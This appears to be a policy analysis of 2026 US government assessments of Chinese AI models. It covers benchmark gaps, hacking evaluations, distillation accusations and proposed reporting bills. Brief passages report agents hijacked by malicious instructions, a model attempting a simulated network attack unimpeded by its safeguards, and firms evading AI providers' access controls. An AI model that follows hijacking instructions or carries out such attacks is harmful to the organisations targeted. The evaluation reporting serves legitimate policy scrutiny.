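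| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
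| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics (three contests) | 96–97% | 90–93% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

On the three tests in the top rows, DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points. On the other six, it is no more than 7 points behind. CAISI weighted each field equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. Counting only these nine tests, the top three rows carry half the weight. Weighting all nine tests equally would have produced a smaller gap.

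CAISI's weighting is still defensible. A test on which every model scores above 90 percent cannot separate good models from better ones, so the harder tests should count for more. Private tests also guard against models trained on the questions. Training on the questions does not explain the whole pattern, though, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

CAISI says it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results. It also published a finding that an office seeking only to flatter American industry could have left out. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

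The comparison with DeepSeek's own claims is less fair. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, but read the company's published scores as placing it level with American models about two months old. According to CFR, however, DeepSeek had conceded in its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months. The company and the American government therefore actually disagreed by two to five months.

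CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag depends on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model that it considered about as capable as V4 Pro, but the published table of scores omits GPT-5. CAISI also gives error ranges for its ratings but not for the lag, the number that newspapers and legislators are most likely to repeat.

### When the tests change

CAISI's next subject was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement in Silicon Valley that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Z.ai rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

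CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disagreed. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, the private software test, and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. That puts it roughly six months behind, compared with eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some of China's apparent two-month gain between the spring and the summer could have come from a change of tests, though GLM-5.2 may really have been closer to the frontier. The July score table has no abstract-reasoning test, and abstract reasoning was one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. It also includes a second hacking test, ExploitBench, which was missing in May. On several tests that both models took, their scores are too close to tell apart. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's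 model (42 percent against 44), with standard errors of about 5 points.

CAISI also disclosed that it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. GLM-5.2 and the American models differed by at most 3 points on those tests, so a tester unaware of the prompt could have mistakenly reported a clear American lead in mathematics.

An outsider with enough computing power can repeat much of this work, because CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from a public website, used public tests for most of the scores, and published its settings. PortBench is private, however, so readers must trust CAISI on the test that best supports its disagreement with Z.ai. Outsiders also cannot repeat the American half of the hacking comparison, because CAISI ran the American models without some of the safeguards that block ordinary users. It was measuring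 the most each model could do, which may be more than a paying customer can get from it.

CAISI dated the assessment 8 July, and NIST (2026) published a summary on 17 July, a month after the model's release. The text includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so editing continued until the day of publication. For most of that month, readers who wanted an independent measurement had to rely on private testers and enthusiastic online commentary.

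### Kimi K3 in a week

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service, with the weights due by 27 July. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the article noted that American companies were building newer systems. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects described K3 as a true frontier model and put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

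On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release, the US government's CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. The assessment used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. K3 never reached the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

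The two institutes also asked K3 to attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

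The governments tested only hacking, so these results do not show that Axios or Interconnects was wrong about K3 in general. The institutes said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and that their overall hacking rating for K3 came from ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary and showed a wider margin of error for K3 than for other models. They also reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 21.4 percent two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. A change in the test set-up could explain the gap, but the gap suggests that differences of 2 or 3 points are not very meaningful.

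The joint test also gave readers something close to a second opinion, which CAISI's other reports lack. CAISI has no equivalent of the dissents in an NIE, so the public would not know if its statisticians disagreed about how to weight the five fields.

| | Threat assessment, 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | None | About 8 months | Matches an American model 6 months older | Scores for hacking only |
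| Forecast date | 2030, for China's aim | None | None | None |
| Stated uncertainty | Likelihood, but no confidence level | Error ranges for overall ratings | Error ranges for scores | Error ranges, labelled preliminary |
| Dissent | None | None | None | None, but two governments took part |
| Method outsiders can repeat | None | In large part | In large part | In part |

None of these documents forecasts what AI models will be able to do by a given date, although CAISI could easily publish such a forecast. CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 by 1 May 2026. If Chinese developers stay eight months behind, one of them should match that model around the end of the year, and CAISI could check the prediction with the same tests.

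### How many months behind?

The official figures fall within a wide range of outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
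| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched | About 6 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Interconnects | The frontier after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months before it, which agrees with the lower end of UK AISI's range. The UK result is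 relevant to China because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison would miss a strong Chinese model that nobody could download. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends.

The estimated gap can also depend on how it is calculated. Suppose American companies release models scoring 140 in January, 147 in July and 154 the following January, when a Chinese model scores 150. One could call the Chinese model six months behind because it beats the July model, or not behind at all because no American model had scored more than 150 before that month. A straight line through the American scores passes 150 about three and a half months before the Chinese release. The blogger scaling01 sets out these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the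 line because it isn't biased in either direction. However, the line can hide a sudden jump, and some people think Kimi K3 was one.

Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. On another page, it found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or the two calculations may match models differently, but a politician could quote either four months or almost seven for the same gap.

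The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, reported that China had nearly closed the gap on another measure, Arena scores, according to Fortune (2026). Arena users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine the rankings. Voters can more easily judge whether an answer is pleasant than whether a model could rewrite a large program, and CAISI found Chinese models weakest on long, difficult tasks.

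Together, the estimates from 2026 suggest that the best public Chinese models were between three and eight months behind in the summer of that year. The lag was probably shorter than in 2025, at least for hacking. A more exact figure would mostly reflect the choice of tests and method.

### What the tests can miss

Governments can test only the models they can get, so their comparisons may miss stronger unreleased ones. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released that February, on one public index. By that measure, China was about two months behind. But Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February, and the post argues that Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. If so, comparing finished models instead of released ones would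 put the gap at about six months.

CAISI's July scores support part of that argument. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent of the available points, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected users, earned 57 percent. An assessment without Mythos Preview would have made the American lead in hacking look much smaller.

Chinese developers may hold models back too. In August, Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The company may have been sincere, but such a warning also promotes the model. NIST has since listed a notice on the model. A Chinese military laboratory would have no reason to announce such a model.

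Poor testing can also understate a rival's capabilities. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and limits on how much text a model can use. On each test, it gave every model the same limit on text read and written. This is reasonable, but customers usually budget in money, and those who choose a cheaper model can afford more attempts. A comparison at equal cost might show a smaller gap.

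The opposite mistake is to trust a developer's own selection of scores. DeepSeek's technical report included tests on which V4 Pro nearly matched the American leaders and left out the three on which CAISI later found it furthest behind. The omission may have been innocent, since PortBench is private and DeepSeek could not have run it. The effect on a reader is still the same as in the example of the four "ahead" reports published out of ten, but here outsiders could download the model and run some of the missing tests themselves.

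Findings about a whole country's models also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, repeated CAISI's finding from the previous September that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. A month later CAISI reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried had hijacked GLM-5.2. Both results can be right, but a legislator who read only the first would have misjudged the newest Chinese model.

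### Whether the gap is the right thing to publish

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), which repeated the DeepSeek finding, argues that governments should pay less attention to the gap between American and Chinese models and more to what Chinese models can already do. A Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. On this view, rankings make governments complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

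The Kimi K3 test is a good example of what CNAS wants. It placed K3 "significantly below the best American models", but K3 also completed a whole attack on a small, weakly defended network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack result would be more useful to a hospital's security staff than the reassuring comparison with American models, because an attacker needs only one working model that they can run on their own machines, where they can also remove its safeguards.

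A government needs comparative results as well as absolute ones, because it has to know how far behind a rival is to decide whether export controls are working or whether its own developers have time for a slower, safer release. CAISI already has both kinds of result from the same tests and could put both at the top of each report.

CNAS also complained that by 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late. CNAS proposed a deadline of 72 hours after each model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days and covered one field, which suggests that three days would be enough for a first warning but not for judging a model's overall ability. A hurried result could do harm if newspapers quoted it without its margin of error. CAISI could reduce that risk by publishing early results field by field and waiting to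 estimate the gap in months.

The largest remaining gap in the public record is how the US government tests American models before their release. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore know more about how the government tests Chinese models than about how it tests unreleased American ones. Some secrecy is reasonable to protect the test questions and companies' plans, but a government can describe how it tests, who decides and what counts as a dangerous result without publishing the questions, as CAISI does for PortBench.

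## The 2026 accusations that Chinese firms copied American models

CAISI's tests show roughly how far Chinese models trail American ones, but not how their developers got so close. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an explanation, accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November two committees of the House of Representatives concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

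Readers of these documents may treat three separate claims as one: that Chinese companies distilled American models, that they broke contracts or laws in doing so, and that this is why the gap has narrowed. There is strong evidence of distillation and a strong case that many of the companies broke contracts, but the evidence that distillation explains the narrowing gap is weak.

### What the agencies alleged

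To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that developers now commonly use the technique to create training data. American companies also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

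*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) sets out the agencies' allegations company by company.

| Company | Period | American models targeted | What the company improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Kimi K3 and K2 |
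| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also said the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location. They said that if a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

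The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that the government gave orders. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. Others have tended to make stronger claims. CyberScoop described the practice as "tacitly encouraged", and in April Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China, had already called it part of a "state-backed campaign".

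### What the agencies showed

The allegations are much more specific than anything the intelligence agencies wrote about Chinese AI in their annual threat assessment. But the agencies published little that would let a reader check the allegations. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot have one footnote, to DeepSeek's own technical report, and the agencies do not explain how they knew which answers from American models went into which Chinese model.

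Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates. Even so, the list explains little about the original R1, the version that alarmed American investors. It also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

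The Moonshot list has smaller oddities. It appears to count one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers probably broke no terms. None of this disproves the campaigns, but someone should have caught the slips before three agencies signed the document.

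The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. They gave no corrected figure. DeepSeek had disclosed in its report that the number covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many newspapers ignored this caveat, so the agencies were right to correct the public impression.

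### What came from the companies

Several of the advisory's most striking details had appeared seven months earlier in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. The advisory includes both claims. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also cited industry disclosures about networks that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had described one network with more than 20,000.

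It makes sense for the agencies to use this material, because a company can see who is sending questions to its model, while an intelligence agency would have to break into somebody's network to learn the same thing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company has shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The agencies must have had other sources too, since they listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose traffic Anthropic cannot observe. But readers cannot tell which allegations rest on secret intelligence, which on company records and which on both.

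OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation by Chinese firms in February. The White House repeated the charge in a memo in April, the agencies issued their advisory in September, and the House committees relied on the advisory in November. Counting these as four or five independent confirmations is the same mistake as counting four reports from one informant as four confirmations.

### The House committees' finding

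The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their joint report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. The committees gathered new evidence from documents and briefings provided by Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees learned that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and that DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

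None of this shows how Chinese companies trained their models. The committees' third finding addresses that question and begins, "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Bot Mutiny traced the finding's support to the September advisory and to a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. The committees presented the Forbes figure as reported, not confirmed. If it is right, Chinese developers also owe part of their progress to data they buy in an ordinary market, which weakens the case that they owe it to extraction.

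The foreword, by the two Republican chairmen, is blunter than the advisory. The agencies had written that Chinese companies, "likely" with the government's knowledge, were using distillation "in an attempt to bridge" the gap. The chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." They replaced the companies with Beijing, dropped "likely" and treated the attempt as a success. Editors removed doubts from the Iraq estimate in much the same way, but here both texts are public, so anyone can compare them.

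The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, which may contain good evidence for the third finding, but the public cannot check. When the chairmen opened the inquiry in April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already cited growing concern about unauthorised distillation, so the committees had a view of the issue before they investigated it.

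"Apparent progress" is also an awkward phrase, because "apparent" can mean visible or illusory. The chairmen themselves warned that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An attacker with that model can do the same damage whether Z.ai copied the skill or developed it.

### Evidence that distillation happened

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution, which it based on internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

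The September figures reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) are much larger. They cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
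| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The short periods may be the busiest ones, and the agencies did not accuse Xiaomi. Anthropic can also see only the questions and answers, not what a company later did with them. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, since the agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude's coding tool to develop its own software. Still, hundreds of accounts sent slight variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, which is hard to explain as anything but data collection.

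Other American companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare recounts that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, but CNAS (2026) notes that Google did not identify who was responsible.

The best evidence from outside these companies comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025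 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of similar papers. These papers prove that Chinese developers, including one of the six accused companies, trained models on American outputs. They can't settle whether anyone ran a covert campaign of millions of queries, because nobody would describe one in a journal.

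### Terms of service and the law

OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission, and the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. If Anthropic's description of the fraudulent accounts is accurate, the Chinese companies broke its terms before they trained anything on Claude's outputs.

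The agencies accused the companies of violating terms of use, which is a breach of contract but not in itself a crime. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. Opening accounts under false identities could raise separate questions of fraud, and a court might treat the extraction of hidden reasoning as theft of a trade secret. The chairmen used the word "stolen", but whether the companies stole anything is still an open legal question.

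American officials were more careful in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against genuine theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

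The reply is true of distillation in general but does not address the fake accounts. It also comes close to an admission that Chinese companies distil American models. Beijing's public answers were blunter. The commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", and an embassy spokesman described them as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

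### How much of the progress it explains

Whether distillation explains the narrowing gap depends on what would have happened without it. For example, if the gap had shrunk from nine months to five, but would have shrunk only to eight without distillation, then distillation would account for three of the four months. Nobody has published an estimate of this kind. EconoTimes points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

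The agencies wrote that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns showed distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' development. This does not follow, because a company can spend heavily on something that helps only a little. Scale is also a poor guide to how much the copied answers helped. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That amount could still matter, because developers use such answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as the Shanghai researchers hoped theirs would.

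The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* offers a better argument. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The institute argues that a repeated cycle of extraction, training and release explains this steady gap better than independent innovation, which should sometimes put China ahead or leave it much further behind. It adds that China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to keep up on its own.

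One would expect this pattern from distillation, but other ways of following American developers would produce it too. A Chinese developer can read American papers, hire people who have worked abroad, or learn from a release that an approach works, as DeepSeek could have learned from o1. Each of these would also leave it some months behind. If Chinese companies have distilled American models all along, that could explain why they stay close, but it could explain why they have got closer only if they distilled more or used better methods. Anthropic's figures suggest a large increase in distillation in 2026, although part of that could reflect better detection.

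Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed with the official, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their view is compatible with Anthropic's claim. The official and the two others spoke anonymously and gave no figures.

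Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the House select committee in April that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations which American researchers recognise. The published work is the best-supported part of the case against the official's view, because anyone can read the papers and use the methods. It shows that Chinese developers can innovate, but not how far behind they would be if they relied on innovation alone.

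### Who gains from each reading

American AI companies want protection from competitors that sell models with similar abilities for less. If Chinese models are good because they copy American ones, governments have a reason to help block the copying, and investors have less reason to fear that a rival can match American work cheaply. Two senior House Republicans cited the threat from Chinese models when they urged President Trump to support low-cost American ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

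Officials who favour restrictions on chips can cite distillation whether the gap between American and Chinese models widens or narrows. Rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic, which supports them, argues that the progress came partly from distilling American models, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so the restrictions are still worthwhile. Reuters drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that distillation could undercut chip controls by letting developers draw on their rivals' work, and both may be partly right.

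Beijing wants to avoid new restrictions and to present its companies as innovators. In April its embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. People who work with Chinese developers may also prefer to credit the engineers they know.

These motives justify asking for evidence, but not dismissing the claims. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its figures, but it also has the server records, and making the accusation meant admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its defences. The agencies could have strengthened their case by alleging that Beijing ran the campaigns, but they chose the weaker word. The Shanghai researchers had no motive to help Washington when they warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work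 and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### Evidence that could settle the question

American companies could publish monthly counts of suspected extraction, broken down by Chinese company and by skill, with an outside auditor checking how they identified the accounts. Researchers could then see whether a Chinese model improved more at the skills its developer had extracted than at skills nobody had targeted, and whether the improvement came a few months after the extraction. Dates would also resolve the problem with the DeepSeek list. Publishing the counts would not expose an informant, though the companies would need to hide the signals they use to detect fake accounts.

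Anthropic's new safeguards provide a rough test of how much Chinese progress depends on extracting data from Claude. In October the company reported early results suggesting that distillers could harvest 90 to 99 percent less data. If extraction from Claude is the main source of Chinese progress, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind, especially those from companies that used Claude most. CAISI's regular tests would show whether they do. The results would need careful interpretation, because the companies may have stored old answers or switched to GPT or Gemini, and CNAS notes that they can also distil from one another. Washington also announced further limits on China's access to chips in November, which could widen the gap independently of the safeguards.

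A controlled experiment would avoid these complications. With permission from an American developer, CAISI could make two copies of an open-weight model that has not gone through the last stages of training. It would train one on several million answers from a leading American model and the other on the same number of answers from elsewhere, such as human experts or an older open-weight model. The difference in their scores would measure what the American answers add. Based on CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an advantage of 115 points on CAISI's scale would be worth roughly two months.

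Companies could also test whether their answers ended up in a Chinese model. The agencies advised them to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. But a company might suspect honest customers by mistake and give them worse answers without telling them. A harmless alteration, such as an unusual but correct choice of words in certain contexts, could serve as a marker. If the same wording later appeared in an open-weight Chinese model, the company could publish the marker and anyone could check. Outsiders have traced a model's origins before. An independent developer discovered that Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, which Anysphere had not disclosed.

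The intelligence agencies and the committees could state, without revealing any secret report, which allegations rest on intelligence that did not come from American companies, how confident analysts are that distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap, and whether any agency disagrees. They could also disclose whether the classified annex contains an estimate of how wide the gap would be without distillation. If it does not, members of Congress who are cleared to read it can judge the committees' third finding no better than the public can.

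## Proposals to require public assessments of Chinese AI

Congress could order officials to supply details like these. Between November 2025 and August 2026, members introduced three bills that would require a government report on Chinese AI, and the House committee that drafts spending bills added a similar requirement to one of its bills. None appears to have become law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors often reintroduce lapsed bills. The four texts differ widely in what the public would get to read.

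### An estimate that could stay secret

The *China AI Threat Assessment Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems within 180 days. Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and the House sent it to its Intelligence Committee.

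A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) would require the agencies to agree on a joint text, rate their confidence and record their dissents. But the sponsors mostly ask whether Chinese systems discriminate by ethnicity, religion or politics, whether Beijing could use them for surveillance and propaganda, and how their spread would affect democracy. They also ask about training data and model designs, but not about the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI or the supply of chips, and they don't request a forecast. They do want recommendations for countering malign uses, which NIEs normally leave to policymakers.

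The bill does not provide for a public version. If officials later released part of the estimate, they would choose which part, as they did with the Iraq estimate in 2002. Congress could prevent that by asking for an unclassified summary, as it did with the Iran estimate.

### The Senate's annual report

Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a regular report on Chinese AI. They introduced their bill on 7 August 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics legislative tracker *China AI Power Report Act of 2026*. PolicySoup's *S. 5382 (119th)* lists only one later step, referral to the Foreign Relations Committee.

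The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report within 180 days and then annually for three years. They would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of defence and energy, among others. The 16 required subjects include chips, the machines that make them, AI models, state funding, humanoid robots and smuggling. For each important Chinese model, the secretaries would give the number of parameters, training compute, test scores, and any advanced capabilities in hacking or biology. They would also judge whether the model could "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research and compare it with the best American models. Their priorities would include technology that nobody has yet deployed or disclosed, which CAISI cannot test.

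Nobody could supply everything on the list. For example, the sponsors want the total number of tokens each model has processed worldwide. But anyone can run an open-weight model on a private machine without telling its developer, so no government could count all the tokens. Officials who must give a figure will probably guess, and readers may mistake the guess for a measurement.

The secretaries would have to submit the report in unclassified form, but they could add a classified annex. Only three things would have to appear in the unclassified part:

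- how many AI chips leading Chinese entities made in the past year;
- how many China will probably make in the coming year, and in which factories;
- how far Chinese AI technology has spread to other countries, and how.

Even these are subject to the protection of classified information and of sources and methods. The secretaries could move everything else into the annex, including training compute and the ability to automate AI research. Readers could learn a lot about the race from an assessment of that ability, because a lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI can speed up AI research but may mean little otherwise.

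An unclassified report would not necessarily be published either. The secretaries would send theirs to seven congressional committees, but no clause requires anyone to post it online. Legislators have written such requirements for other reports. A June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives directs the State Department to post the unclassified part of an assessment of adversaries' use of generative AI on a public website, and allows a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The Senate Intelligence Committee likewise ordered publication of the unclassified version of a report on foreign scam centres. The committees that received the China AI report might well release it, but they could also wait for a convenient moment.

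### What counts as a chip

The required chip figures sound simple, and officials have published one before. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Disclosing this was fairly safe because he gave only a round upper limit and no source, and Beijing already knows the exact number.

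An annual series would need better definitions. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so officials would report twice the output if they counted pieces instead of packages. A chip count also doesn't reflect how powerful each chip is. Total computing power would be more informative, and the U.S. Senate bill would require the secretaries to estimate it, but not to publish the estimate.

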